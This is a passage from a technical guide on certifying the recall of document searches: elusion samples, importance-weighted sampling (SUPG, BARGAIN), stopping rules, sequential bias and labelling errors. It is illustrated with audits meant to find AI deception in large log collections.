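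In the common-risk version, suppose the auditor labels 1,000 candidates and 300 are relevant. With *a₁* = 0.025, the lower limit is about 27,200 relevant documents. The 3,000 clean labels from the excluded set now have to support a bound with *a₀* = 0.025 instead of 0.05, which raises the limit on misses from about 9,900 to 12,200. The certificate is

recall ≥ 27,200 / (27,200 + 12,200) ≈ 69%

compared with 75 percent when the auditor knew the number found. About four of the six lost points come from splitting the permitted error, and only two from the uncertainty about the number found. The split doesn't have to be equal. With *a₀* = 0.04 and *a₁* = 0.01, the same labels would certify about 71.5 percent, but the auditor has to choose the split before seeing them.

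In the rare-risk version, a sample of 1,000 candidates would include about three relevant documents. With three hits, the lower limit on the number of relevant documents among all the candidates is only about 62, and certified recall falls to 0.5 percent. Reading all the candidates would raise it to only 3 percent, so the main problem is still the excluded set.

When nearly all the candidates are relevant, a small sample is enough to set the lower bound on the share that is relevant. Tran-Truong and colleagues rely on this for documents their system has already classified as relevant. As with a randomly drawn benchmark, if all 59 sampled documents are relevant, that is enough for a lower bound of 95 percent.

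Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's own example gives a much better result with fewer labels. A search of 100,000 sentences selects 30,000. The auditor labels 500 of those and finds 100 relevant, then labels 300 of the excluded sentences and finds none. With 95 percent confidence, the search found at least 4,983 relevant sentences and missed at most 853, so recall is at least 85 percent. One relevant sentence among the 300 would have raised the limit on misses to 1,287 and lowered certified recall to 79 percent. The 800 labels are enough here because at least 5 percent of the collection is relevant, compared with 0.013 percent in the rare-risk version.

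### Why a fixed sample size says little about recall

Many audits choose their sample size by a rule such as "95 percent confidence, plus or minus 5 percent". The number comes from the formula for estimating a share *p* of a large population:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / margin²

With *p* = 0.5, the worst case, and a margin of 0.05, this gives a sample size of 385. The margin applies to the share of the sampled set that is relevant. In the running example, five percent of the excluded set is 495,000 documents, 16 times the number of relevant documents the search found even in the common-risk version. If none of the 385 sampled documents is labeled relevant, the exact bound is tighter, but it still allows about 77,000 misses. Certified recall is then 28 percent in the common-risk version and 0.4 percent in the rare-risk version.

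A margin of 2 percent requires about 2,400 labels. The law firm Sidley quotes a court-appointed special master who described elusion samples of 1,000 to 2,400 documents as typical. Grossman and Cormack explain the mistake with a survey. Suppose that 2 percent of Canadians, or 760,000 people, believe the earth is flat. A poll of 2,400 people with a margin of 2 percent gives an estimate of 760,000 plus or minus 760,000, because the margin is 2 percent of all Canadians. Estimating the number of flat-earthers to within 2 percent of that number would require a margin of 15,200 people, or 0.04 percent of all Canadians. The same formula would then require a poll of more than 5 million people.

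The same sample can also support very different claims about recall, depending on how many relevant documents the search found. In ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, reviewers label 383 of 100,000 excluded documents, which meets the rule of 95 percent confidence with a margin of error of plus or minus 5 points. Five of the 383 are relevant, which suggests that the search missed between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents. Recall is then between 91 and 99 percent if the search found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57 and 91 percent if it found 4,000.

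*Accelerating Discovery* (2025) applies the rule to literature screening. To check a language model's decisions on 8,482 sources, the researchers drew 368, the number the formula gives for a set of that size, and reported 96 percent agreement between the model and human reviewers. The model had marked only 11 of the 368 as relevant. Even if those 11 were exactly the relevant sources in the sample, the lower bound on the model's recall would be only 76 percent, because the bound depends only on the number of relevant sources and how many of them the model caught.

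ACEDS recommends working backwards from the recall target. With 4,000 relevant documents found, 75 percent recall allows 1,333 misses among the 100,000 excluded documents, an elusion rate of 1.33 percent. If the auditor expects a rate of about 0.65 percent, they can draw a sample of 1,078 and conclude that the true rate is below 1.33 percent if the sample contains no more than seven relevant documents. The auditor needs a rough idea of the elusion rate before drawing the sample, and a wrong guess leads to an unnecessarily large sample or a failed test.

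## Reducing the number of labels when relevant documents are rare

A uniform random sample consists almost entirely of documents that nobody would suspect of being relevant. An auditor usually has a cheap model's proxy score for each excluded document, and labeling the highest-scoring ones first finds missed documents much faster. This saves fewer labels when the goal is to certify recall, because the certificate must also cover the low-scoring documents.

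### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the excluded set into bands by score and draws a random sample from each. To estimate the total number of relevant documents missed, the auditor multiplies each band's size by the share of its sample that is relevant, then adds the results.

Suppose that in the rare-risk version, the 1,000,000 highest-scoring excluded documents contain 900 of the 990 relevant documents that the search missed. A uniform sample of 3,000 excluded documents would contain 0.3 relevant documents on average. If the auditor instead labels 2,000 of the 1,000,000 highest-scoring documents and 1,000 of the other 8,900,000, the average rises to about 1.8.

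The same plan weakens a strict upper bound. If neither sample contains a relevant document and the auditor splits the 5 percent chance of error equally between the bands, the top band could hold up to about 1,840 missed documents and the rest up to about 32,800. A uniform sample of 3,000 with no relevant documents would have limited the total to 9,900. Moving labels to the top band leaves fewer for the low-scoring documents, so the bound must allow for more misses there.

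### Why the weights follow the square root of the score

Importance sampling gives documents different chances of selection. To correct for this, the auditor weights each result by the document's chance of selection in a uniform sample, divided by its actual chance. A document that was ten times as likely to be drawn as in a uniform sample counts a tenth as much.

It seems natural to make the chance proportional to the score. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, showed that this is usually no better than uniform sampling, and that the chance should follow the square root of the score. Their proof assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that a share *a* of the documents with score *a* are relevant. If *u* is a document's chance in a uniform draw and *w* its actual chance, the variance of the estimate from one draw is

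variance = sum over documents of *a* × *u*² / *w* − (average score)²

The auditor can change only the probabilities *w*, which must add up to 1. Shifting a little probability from one document to another stops helping when *a* / *w*² is the same for all documents, so the best *w* is proportional to √*a*.

For example, suppose 1 percent of documents have a score of 0.25 and the rest have a score of 0.0001:

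| Chance of selection | Labels spent on high-scoring documents | Labels needed for the same precision of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1% | 12,000 |
| Proportional to the score | 96% | 12,000 |
| Proportional to its square root | 34% | 1,000 |

With proportional weights, a relevant document from the low-scoring group counts 2,500 times as much as one from the high-scoring group, so drawing just one can distort the estimate. With square-root weights, it counts 50 times as much. Stanford DAWN's *Accelerating Queries over Unstructured Data with ML, Part 2* (2020) explains that the usual rule for importance sampling doesn't fit because the true label is either yes or no, while the score only estimates it.

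If the scores are bad, weighting the sample by them can make the estimate worse than uniform sampling would. Kang and colleagues therefore draw 10 percent of the sample uniformly. But a document with a score near zero still has only about a tenth of the chance of being drawn that it would have in a fully uniform sample, so a strict bound on misses among such documents would take about ten times as many labels as uniform sampling.

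### Choosing a threshold for a recall target

In a recall-target query, the auditor sets a recall target, a permitted probability of failure and a number of labels. The system chooses a score threshold and returns every document above it. The best threshold is the highest one that reaches the target, because it returns the fewest documents to read. Kang and colleagues developed their system, SUPG, partly for biologists who had nine months of video of flowers and wanted to find at least 90 percent of the frames with hummingbirds. Less than 0.1 percent of the frames had them.

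A simple method is to label a random sample and pick the threshold that captures 90 percent of its relevant documents. Chance can make recall in the sample higher than in the whole collection, so this method missed the target in up to half of the runs in one test, sometimes with recall of only about 20 percent. SUPG adds a margin:

1. Score every document with the cheap model.
2. Draw a sample with square-root weights, plus the uniform part, and label it.
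3. Find the highest threshold that reaches the target in the weighted sample.
4. Use the variation in the sample to calculate a stricter target, and lower the threshold until the sample meets it.
5. Return everything above the threshold, along with any relevant documents from the sample.

Kang and colleagues also tested thresholds set on one collection and used on another. A threshold chosen for 95 percent recall on ordinary photographs gave only 54 percent recall on foggy versions. An auditor should therefore choose a new threshold for each new batch of logs.

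SUPG calculates its margin from the central limit theorem, which describes averages in large samples, so its guarantee is exact only as the sample size approaches infinity. Kang and colleagues found that it worked well in their tests with more than 100 labels, but they left guarantees for finite samples to future work.

Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, tested SUPG on a set of 50,000 images that included 50 hummingbirds. They sorted the images by score and relabelled a run of 100 as relevant. In some versions of this test, SUPG missed a 90 percent recall target more than 75 percent of the time, although the permitted failure rate was 10 percent. If the 100 images have the lowest scores, SUPG's sample will usually contain none of them. Only about 40 of its 400 labels go to uniformly drawn images, and those 40 would include one of the 100 less than one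 time in ten. The test is artificial, but SUPG also missed its target on OntoNotes, an unaltered text dataset from its original evaluation.

### BARGAIN's test and its results

Zeighami and colleagues designed BARGAIN to give a guarantee that holds at any sample size. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026), which builds on SUPG, describes this as an improvement to SUPG's statistics that is separate from the paper's own changes.

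For recall targets, the strict version of BARGAIN draws a uniform sample and keeps the relevant documents. For each possible threshold, it then runs a test that works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that each relevant document will score above the threshold. After each document, the gambler's wealth changes by a factor of

1 + bet × (*X* − target)

where *X* is 1 if the document scores above the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. If the threshold's true recall is below the target, the bets lose money on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 10 is at most 10 percent. A threshold that gets there passes. BARGAIN picks the highest one that passes.

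With a 90 percent target and the largest bet BARGAIN allows, each relevant document above the threshold multiplies the wealth by 1.083, and each one below it cuts the wealth to a quarter. The wealth therefore needs at least 29 relevant documents to reach 10. In the rare-risk version, where 1,290 of 10,000,000 documents are relevant, the auditor would need a uniform sample of about 225,000 documents to expect 29 relevant ones.

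BARGAIN also has a relaxed version, which looks for relevant documents only where the scores suggest they are common. Zeighami and colleagues compared both with SUPG on eight datasets, with 400 labels and a 90 percent recall target. Higher precision means less to read:

| Dataset | Documents or images | Share relevant | Precision, SUPG | Precision, BARGAIN strict | Precision, BARGAIN relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
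| Game reviews | 855 | 23% | 34% | 41% | 40% |
| Court opinions | 1,000 | 59% | 78% | 83% | 82% |
| Screenplays | 1,000 | 22% | 28% | 33% | 33% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 1,000 | 25% | 46% | 52% | 51% |
| OntoNotes | 11,165 | 2% | 13% (missed target) | 2.5% | 28% |
| TACRED (text) | 22,631 | 2% | 11% | 2.4% | 22% |
| ImageNet (hummingbirds) | 50,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 98% |
| Street video | 973,085 | 29% | 45% | 59% | 56% |

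On the first four datasets, GPT-4o supplied the reference labels and the smaller GPT-4o-mini the scores.

The strict version works well when relevant documents are common but is useless when they are rare. On ImageNet, a uniform sample of 400 images contains 0.4 hummingbirds on average, so the strict version had to return nearly the whole dataset.

### Why a strict guarantee forces low precision

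Zeighami and colleagues prove that other methods face the same problem. Their result covers any method that samples documents independently, never favours lower scores over higher ones, returns everything above a threshold, and guarantees recall of at least 50 percent on every possible collection. Suppose the method labels *k* of *n* documents, *r* of which are relevant:

1. Take the *r* documents with the lowest scores. Each draw has at most an *r*/*n* chance of landing on one, so the whole sample misses them with probability at least (1 − *r*/*n*)^*k*.
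2. Imagine a second collection that is identical except that all of these low-scoring documents are relevant. They then make up at least half of its relevant documents.
3. If the sample misses them, the method sees the same labels in both collections and chooses the same threshold.
4. To reach its target in the second collection, the threshold has to be low enough to include some of them. The method therefore returns nearly everything in the first collection as well.

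If *d* is the permitted probability of failure, the method returns nearly everything with probability at least

(1 − *r*/*n*)^*k* − *d*

In the rare-risk version, this comes to 63 percent with 3,000 labels and a 5 percent chance of failure. Above about 23,000 labels, the formula sets no limit, but the minimum number of labels for any audit still applies.

With the relaxed version, the guarantee does not hold for some collections. It uses half its labels to find a score below which relevant documents are sparse. It starts with a group of 150 documents with scores around 0.5. If the labels show that less than 2 percent of the group is relevant, it moves up to 0.75, then 0.875, and so on. It then ignores everything below the last score where it found relevant documents to be sparse, and uses the remaining labels to set a threshold among the documents above that score.

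The guarantee now covers only relevant documents in the region where they are dense. Recall still reached the target on the datasets in the table because few relevant documents lay outside that region. But when Zeighami and colleagues raised the setting from 2 percent to 5 percent or more, the relaxed version began to miss its target on OntoNotes.

Even 2 percent is far too high for the rare-risk version, where 0.3 percent of the candidate set and 0.01 percent of the excluded set are relevant. The guarantee might cover only a few documents at the top of the ranking, so an auditor who quoted "90 percent recall" without mentioning the setting would mislead readers.

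### Auditing each new query afresh

Auditors often run related searches, such as one for deception followed by one for lying by omission. SemReuse, built by Tran-Truong and colleagues, saves labels on the second search without assuming that everything the first search rejected is irrelevant. It uses a model to classify how the two conditions are related, then provisionally accepts or rejects documents on that basis. Finally, it draws a new random sample from everything it rejected and calculates an exact recall bound for the new search.

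If the bound is too low, SemReuse labels a whole group of rejected documents, removes that group from the pool and recalculates the bound. It fixes the order of the groups before sampling and divides the permitted error among all the points where it might stop, so stopping early doesn't invalidate the certificate. In the worst case, it labels everything. Because each search gets its own sample, errors in earlier searches can't build up unnoticed.

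The shortcuts were unreliable. Tran-Truong and colleagues wrote 47 search conditions and listed 24 cases where one should imply another. When Llama 3.1 8B labelled 2,000 documents, only one implication held exactly, and the median one failed for 9.3 percent of the documents it should have covered. Two other models answered that more than 60 percent of the documents they had labelled as medicine were not about science. Reusing earlier answers without the audit reduced average recall to between 67 and 69 percent. Recall on the Llama test was 99 percent with the audit, but repairing the errors used up most of the savings, so SemReuse needed only about 5 percent fewer labels than a full search. On large collections that already had consistent labels, it reduced the number of labels by a factor of 2.4 to 15.4.

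The size of the audit sample depends mainly on how common relevant documents are. On a collection of news articles, SemReuse used about 29 audit labels per search whether there were 8,000 articles or 120,000. But a fresh audit for a rare risk needs a larger sample, because fewer of the documents are relevant.

### What scores save in the rare-risk version

If the auditor labels the 100,000 highest-scoring excluded documents, about 1 percent of them, 9,800,000 remain. Ruling out more than 100 misses among those requires labeling about 294,000 documents and finding none relevant, which is 1 percent fewer than the 297,000 needed before.

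Any relevant documents found along the way further reduce the number of labels needed, because they raise the number of misses allowed. In the best case, the 100,000 documents include all 990 that the search missed. The auditor has then found 1,290, and a target of 75 percent allows 430 misses. Establishing that there are no more than 430 takes about 68,000 clean labels. A target of 90 percent would still take about 205,000. This reduction requires no assumption about the scores, since the auditor has found the documents.

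Ruling out a given number of misses with fewer labels requires an assumption about the low-scoring documents. Assuming that relevant documents become no more common as the score falls isn't enough, because they could then be just as common in the remainder as in the band above it. The auditor has to assume a specific decrease. For example, suppose relevant documents are at most a tenth as common among the lowest-scoring 8,800,000 documents as among the 1,000,000 above them. Labeling about 56,000 documents from the higher band and finding none relevant would then be enough to rule out more than 100 misses across both groups. Checking that assumption directly would require labeling a large sample of the low-scoring documents, which the auditor was trying to avoid.

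People who estimate how often AI systems fail have the same difficulty. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *SCARCE* that estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10 percent takes around 10 million random trials. Using a series of increasingly strict thresholds can reduce this to about 100,000 trials, but it requires a score that rises steadily as trials get closer to failure.

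For a targeted corpus, that is a risky assumption, because the kinds of deception that the seeds left out may score low.

### Options for a rare risk

A language model can label the large sample. At a minute per document, a person would need 4,900 hours to label 294,000 documents. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (Kang, 2025) gives 2022 estimates for processing all of Wikipedia of $320 million with human annotators and $300,000 with a commercial language model. The certificate then covers relevance as the model judges it, and if the model overlooks relevant documents, the sample will appear to contain fewer of them than it does. Kang warns that such errors can be correlated with the feature under study, as when an object detector fails in bad weather.

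The auditor can also narrow the collection. If the risk concerns agents that use software tools, it may be reasonable to leave out ordinary conversations. Reducing the excluded set from 9,900,000 documents to 1,000,000 cuts the labels needed to rule out 100 misses from 297,000 to about 30,000. The auditor has to state what was left out and why. Dropping documents because of their low scores also makes the collection smaller, but the scores then determine which documents the certificate doesn't cover.

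An auditor who wants to rely on the scores should report the assumption alongside the result. The auditor could certify recall for documents above a stated score, then state what fraction of the remaining documents could be relevant before overall recall fell below the target. Evidence from similar collections may make the assumption more plausible, but drift like that in the foggy photographs can still make it false.

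The last option is to claim less. If 3,000 labels turn up no further relevant documents, the auditor can report that 300 were found and that, with 95 percent confidence, the elusion rate is below one in 1,000, alongside the certified recall of only 3 percent. This is enough for some purposes. An auditor training a first probe may need only a few hundred varied examples, and can use the 300 documents without claiming to have found most of the relevant documents in the collection.

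## Deciding when to stop searching

The certificates described so far assume that the auditor finishes the search and then tests it once. Real searches usually proceed in rounds. In each round, the team reads some documents, retrains a classifier or adds a detector, checks its progress and decides whether to continue. These repeated checks can invalidate a certificate even if every calculation in it is correct.

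### Sequential bias

Suppose 1 percent of a team's excluded set is relevant, which is too much for its target. A random sample of 299 excluded documents will contain no relevant ones about 5 percent of the time, and the team has accepted that risk. Whenever a sample does contain relevant documents, the team changes the search and draws a new sample. If none of the changes help, the chance of at least one clean sample in ten attempts is

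1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent

Testing repeatedly and stopping at the first good result causes what statisticians call sequential bias. A team that does this tends to stop when chance has made the sample look good, so it overstates its recall.

The same thing happens when a team tracks recall during a search. Someone draws a random sample of relevant documents in advance, and after each batch the team works out what share of them it has found. It stops the first time that share reaches the target. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show that this naive rule falls short even when every document in the collection is relevant. With a target of 50 percent, a sample of *n* documents and a collection of *N*, the team stops at the (*n*/2)th sample document, and its average recall is

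1/2 × *n*/(*n* + 1) × (*N* + 1)/*N*

If a team stops after finding half of a random sample of relevant documents, its average recall is below 50 percent unless the sample includes every relevant document. For example, a sample of ten divides the reading order of the relevant documents into 11 stretches of equal average length, so the fifth sampled document appears on average 5/11 of the way through, at about 45 percent recall. The average shortfall is small, but the team stops below its 50 percent target about 62 percent of the time.

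### Hiding relevant documents from the searchers

Lewis and colleagues avoid the bias by fixing the stopping point before the search begins:

1. Choose a recall target *t* and a permitted chance of error *a*.
2. Label random documents from the whole collection until *r* of them are relevant.
3. Leave those *r* documents in the collection, but don't tell the searchers which ones they are.
4. Calculate *j*, the number of hidden documents that the searchers must find.
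5. Let them search by any method, and stop when they have found *j*.

If the searchers stop too early, at least *j* hidden documents must have been among the first *t* of all relevant documents found. Each hidden document has a chance of at most *t* of being there. So *j* is the smallest number for which

sum over *i* = *j* to *r* of C(*r*, *i*) × *t*^*i* × (1 − *t*)^(*r* − *i*) ≤ *a*

For 80 percent recall with 95 percent confidence, the sample must contain at least 14 items, and with 14 the searchers must find them all. The chance that they find all 14 before reaching 80 percent recall is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4 percent. With 13 items it would be 5.5 percent, which is above the 5 percent limit. They must find 28 items in a sample of 30, and 135 in a sample of 158. Stopping after finding 80 percent of the sample, or 24 of 30, would leave recall below 80 percent six times in ten.

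The team can check the count as often as it likes, because it has already decided which count will end the search. It can also change its methods along the way.

Cormack and Grossman's earlier target rule is a special case in which searchers must find all ten of a hidden set of relevant documents. Finding all ten certifies about 74 percent recall. Cormack and Grossman claimed only 70 percent, so the rule is valid, but it doesn't let the team choose a recall target. A single irrelevant document mislabelled as relevant could also keep the team reading almost to the end of the collection.

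### Why a larger hidden sample can cost less

With a small sample, the searchers have to find nearly all of the hidden documents, so they usually go well past the target. The last relevant documents tend to be far apart in the ranking, which makes each extra point of recall expensive. The table gives the average recall at which the search stops and the number of random labels needed to obtain the hidden sample in the two versions of the running example:

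| Hidden documents | Must find | Average recall at stopping | Random labels, common risk | Random labels, rare risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 4,500 | 109,000 |
| 30 | 28 | 90% | 9,700 | 233,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 51,000 | 1,225,000 |

Lewis and colleagues simulated searches for nine categories of news in a collection of about 161,000 articles. In one category, which covered 3 percent of the articles and was hard to classify, the worst of 100 runs with 14 hidden documents required 152,324 labels. For that category, the worst run required the fewest labels with a hidden sample of 129 documents, which takes only about 4,300 random labels to obtain. In another category, the worst run with 14 hidden documents required 14 times as many labels as the worst run with 30.

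A slightly larger sample isn't always better. With a sample of 21, the searchers must still find every hidden document, so they stop even later than with 14. They can miss one with a sample of 22 and two with a sample of 30.

When relevant documents are rare and easy to find, the smallest sample requires the least reading overall. For news about Algeria, finding each relevant article by random sampling meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones. The search found every relevant article after reading 6,400 articles, so increasing the sample from 14 relevant articles to 30 would have required more reading than the whole search.

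The rare-risk version is harder still because it requires about 7,750 random labels for each hidden document. The search has 23 percent recall, so it would probably find three or four of 14 hidden documents. If the others belong to a kind of deception that the classifier ranks near the bottom, the team may have to read most of the collection before it can stop.

### Rules that use only the search's own labels

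Many teams lack the resources for a hidden sample and rely on heuristics. The simplest is to stop when the yield falls. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, tested a common industry version that stops when 20 or fewer documents in a batch of 200 are relevant. On news articles, it typically missed a 90 percent recall target by about 63 percentage points. In the rare-risk version, where only 0.3 percent of the candidate set is relevant, this rule would almost certainly stop at the first batch.

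The knee method instead compares the search's early yield with its recent yield. The team plots relevant documents found against documents read and finds the bend where the curve flattens. Once it has found at least 150 relevant documents, the team stops if the yield before the bend is at least six times the yield after it. With fewer relevant documents, the ratio must be higher. For example, if a team finds 300 relevant documents in the 10,000 it reads before the bend and 40 in the next 10,000, the ratio is about seven and the team stops.

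Yang and colleagues proposed a model-based estimate, which treats each proxy score as a probability:

estimated recall = (sum of scores of documents read) / (sum of scores of all documents)

A more conservative version, QuantCI, stops the search only when the lower end of a confidence interval for recall reaches the target. Both methods work well if the scores are calibrated. On hard categories, the model gave low scores to the remaining relevant documents, so the plain estimate of recall was too high and the search stopped too early.

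Researchers have used heuristics to build a corpus about AI risk. *The AI risk repository*, a database compiled from published lists of risks, describes screening a search yield of roughly 26,400 records. The team aimed to continue until it had:

- marked all the key papers as relevant
- screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records
- screened more than 10 percent of the records
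- seen no relevant record in the last 50

Together these criteria are stricter than any one of them, but they don't guarantee recall. Even if the last 50 records had been a random sample of 23,800 unread ones, about 1,400 relevant records could still have remained.

### The hypergeometric test

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, developed a test for reviewers who use active learning. The reviewers stop following the ranking and start drawing unread documents at random. They then calculate the smallest number of relevant documents that the unread set must have held, when sampling began, for recall still to be below the target:

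*K* = (all relevant documents found / target) − (those found before sampling) + 1, rounded down

The search stops if a set with *K* relevant documents would have produced so few hits in less than 5 percent of samples. This bound is exact for sampling without replacement and is recalculated as the sample grows.

A random-sampling test for when to stop saves little work when relevant records are rare. One dataset had 5,999 records, 47 of them relevant. Reviewers had passed their 95 percent recall target once they found 45, but to confirm it they still had to rule out three or more relevant records among the remaining 5,029. To do so, they would have to label about 3,200 randomly chosen records and find none relevant. In another dataset they had to rule out 13 or more among 3,369, which takes only about 690 labels.

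Repeating the calculation could introduce sequential bias, which Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge they didn't address formally. In simulations that began below the target, the test stopped too early in about 5 percent of runs, as intended. An auditor who also wants a proof can fix the sample size in advance.

A second version skips the random draw and treats the documents most recently read in ranked order as a random sample. It assumes these are at least as likely to be relevant as the unread ones. This version missed a 95 percent target in about 1 percent of runs, compared with 3 percent for the random version and 39 percent for stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row. But the assumption is false if a classifier trained on fraud ranks flattery below ordinary conversation. Reading thousands of ranked documents without a hit is then little evidence about how much flattery remains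 unread, so only the random version can support a recall certificate.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, simulated searches on 81 sets of documents that people had already labelled in full. They tested 15 stopping rules with a range of settings. The table shows six, with a recall target of 80 percent for the rules that accept one:

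| Rule | Average recall | Recall, 10th to 90th percentile | Runs that missed the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of irrelevant documents in a row | 34% | 0–100% | no target |
| Knee method | 90% | 36–100% | no target |
| Total estimated from the first random sample | 79% | 61–100% | 45% |
| QuantCI | 96% | 90–100% | 3% |
| Hidden relevant documents | 97% | 88–100% | 1% |
| Hypergeometric test | 98% | 97–100% | 0% |

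The hypergeometric test was the only rule that never missed a target, though Müller-Hansen co-authored both the test and the evaluation. The test also stops late. Yang and colleagues had found that its ranked version required 17 times as much reviewing as stopping at the best point for a 90 percent target, compared with 2.4 times for the knee method. Repke and colleagues presumably tested the ranked version too, since they fixed the reading order before applying the rules. They did not count the effort of obtaining the hidden documents.

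They also excluded collections in which less than 1 percent of documents were relevant, so the results may not apply to a rare risk. In early experiments, though, searches often went through long stretches with no relevant documents and then started finding them again, and this probably happens with rare risks too. The researchers suspect that the ranking had been stuck until it came across a new cluster. Most rules stopped the search during these gaps, so a search could miss a whole kind of case.

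*When to stop reviewing* (Kempny, Annac and colleagues, 2026) measured the gaps between relevant records in 35,000 simulations on five datasets. The longest run of irrelevant records between two relevant ones covered 61 percent of a dataset. On average, finding every relevant record would have required reading 2.9 percent of one dataset and 76.9 percent of another. Stopping at a total estimated from an initial sample worked in only 2 percent of simulations, though by a harsh standard that counts a single missed record as a failure. These results show why no fixed percentage or run length suits every collection.

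*A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam, 2025) trains a model to decide when to stop searching for several recall targets. The model did well on six benchmark datasets, but that doesn't guarantee recall on a new collection.

*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) drops the recall target for reviews of medical test accuracy. Its rule instead stops the search when the confidence interval for a test's accuracy lies entirely above or below a chosen threshold. When applied to sensitivity, the share of patients with a disease whom the test detects, the rule reached the same conclusion as the full evidence 93 percent of the time, with only 42 percent recall. That recall is enough for estimating one average, but too low for an auditor who needs every kind of case.

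Practice lags behind this research. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* reports that 57 of 96 reviews that excluded records automatically didn't state their stopping rule.

### Keeping design labels apart from audit labels

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari state that, for any of these certificates to hold, the auditor must fix both the audit rule and the search, or a list of candidate searches, before looking at the audit labels. They point out that even learning whether a search passed or failed reveals information about where it missed documents.

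Suppose the team labels a sample of 3,000 documents from the common-risk excluded set and finds three relevant ones, which puts the upper limit on misses at about 25,600. The team adds words from those three documents to its search, and the new search finds them. If the team then reused the sample, it would count no misses and calculate a limit of 9,900, even if the new search had found no other relevant documents.

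The condition also applies to screening by language models, where the prompt is part of the search. *PARIS* (2026) cites an evaluation of 18 models whose results depended strongly on the wording of the criteria, so a team has good reason to try several prompts. Suppose it tries ten, each with a true recall of 80 percent, on an audit sample with 30 relevant documents. If the prompts miss different documents at random, the highest-scoring prompt will find about 27 on average and appear to have 90 percent recall.

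*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) mostly avoids this problem. The researchers tried their prompt on 28 records, but only to check that the models processed every record and returned the right format, not to choose between prompts by recall. The separation between trial and test records wasn't complete, because the 28 records stayed in the final test and human screeners had already used them for calibration.

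When a language model scores every document, deciding when to stop means choosing a score cutoff. In the tool described in *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), the model gives each record a probability of inclusion and a person then confirms the cutoff. Trying one cutoff after another on the same sample until recall looks high enough reintroduces sequential bias. Lewis and colleagues note that their rule also works here. The auditor ranks the documents by score and lowers the cutoff until it includes *j* of the *r* hidden documents. Repke and colleagues didn't test rankings by large language models, so there is less evidence about how the heuristics perform on them.

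### Continuing after a failed test

The simplest way to continue is to use the failed sample as training data, improve the search and draw a fresh audit sample, which gives a valid test of the new search. But if the team is prepared to repeat this until a search passes, the chances of error add up across the rounds, as in the ten attempts above.

The team can control the total error by dividing it among the tests in advance. With ten planned tests and a total error of 5 percent, each test gets 0.5 percent. Showing that less than 1 percent of the excluded set is relevant then takes 528 clean labels per test instead of 299. A team that doesn't know how many rounds it will need can allow 2.5 percent for the first test and halve that for each later test, so that the total never exceeds 5 percent. The first three tests then need 368, 437 and 505 clean labels, and each later test needs about 69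 more than the one before.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a case where a team can run several tests without lowering the chance of error allowed in each. Suppose a team has combined keyword search, embedding search and a classifier, and wants to know whether it can drop some of them to reduce the reading. Before seeing any audit labels, it fixes the order of the tests and the limit on missed documents. It tests all three detectors together, then the first two, then keyword search alone. It stops at the first failure and keeps the smallest combination that passed. Dropping a detector can't reduce the number of misses, so the team can go wrong only by passing the first combination that exceeds the limit. It can therefore allow the full 5 percent chance of error in every test, and can use the same sample for all of them.

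A team that wants to check after every label needs a bound that remains valid whenever it stops. The betting method used in BARGAIN can provide one. To show that less than 1 percent of a large excluded set is relevant, the team starts a running total at 1 and draws documents from the set at random. Each irrelevant document multiplies the total by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each relevant one multiplies it by 0.2. If 1 percent or more of the set is relevant, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent.

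If the auditor finds no hits, the total reaches 20 after 373 labels, whereas a single test of fixed size needs 299. A hit adds about 200 labels, but the auditor can keep drawing from the same excluded set without starting again. If the team changes the search in response to a hit, it needs a new sample and must have reserved part of its error budget for the new test.

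## Errors by the people and models who label documents

Every calculation so far has treated the labels in the audit sample as correct. The proofs need this assumption because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari define relevance as a fixed yes-or-no property of each document, which the analyst learns by labelling it. The 95 percent confidence level in a recall certificate therefore accounts only for chance error in drawing the sample. If a labeller keeps overlooking one kind of deception, the certificate can be wrong almost every time, and a larger sample won't fix this because the labeller will make the same mistake on the extra documents.

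### Relevant documents that a reader rejected

In the running example, the auditor read all 100,000 candidates and knew exactly how many were relevant. Suppose instead that the readers in the common-risk version recognise only 80 percent of the 30,000 relevant candidates. They accept 24,000 for the corpus and reject the other 6,000. The search missed another 990 relevant documents, so true recall is 24,000 / 30,990, or 77 percent.

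An elusion sample comes only from the 9,900,000 documents that the search excluded, so it cannot contain any of the 6,000. Even if the sample were large enough to determine the number of misses exactly, at 990, the auditor would report recall of 24,000 / 24,990, or 96 percent.

Readers can also accept irrelevant candidates, which makes the number found too high, or overlook a relevant document in the elusion sample, which makes the number missed too low. Both errors raise the reported recall. Only marking an irrelevant document in the elusion sample as relevant lowers it.

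An 80 percent catch rate is generous for human readers. Grossman and Cormack distinguish the recall of a search from end-to-end recall, which counts a document only if the search finds it and the reader labels it correctly. In their 2011 study, human reviewers' recall ranged from 25 to 80 percent and averaged 59 percent. Another study they cite found an average of 50 percent.

### Sampling accepted, rejected and unread documents

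The remedy is to draw a separate random sample from each group of documents: those the readers accepted, those they rejected and those nobody read. In an article for ACEDS, Douglas Forrest illustrates this with an invented review of 5,000,000 documents, using the sample sizes from an order in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust case:

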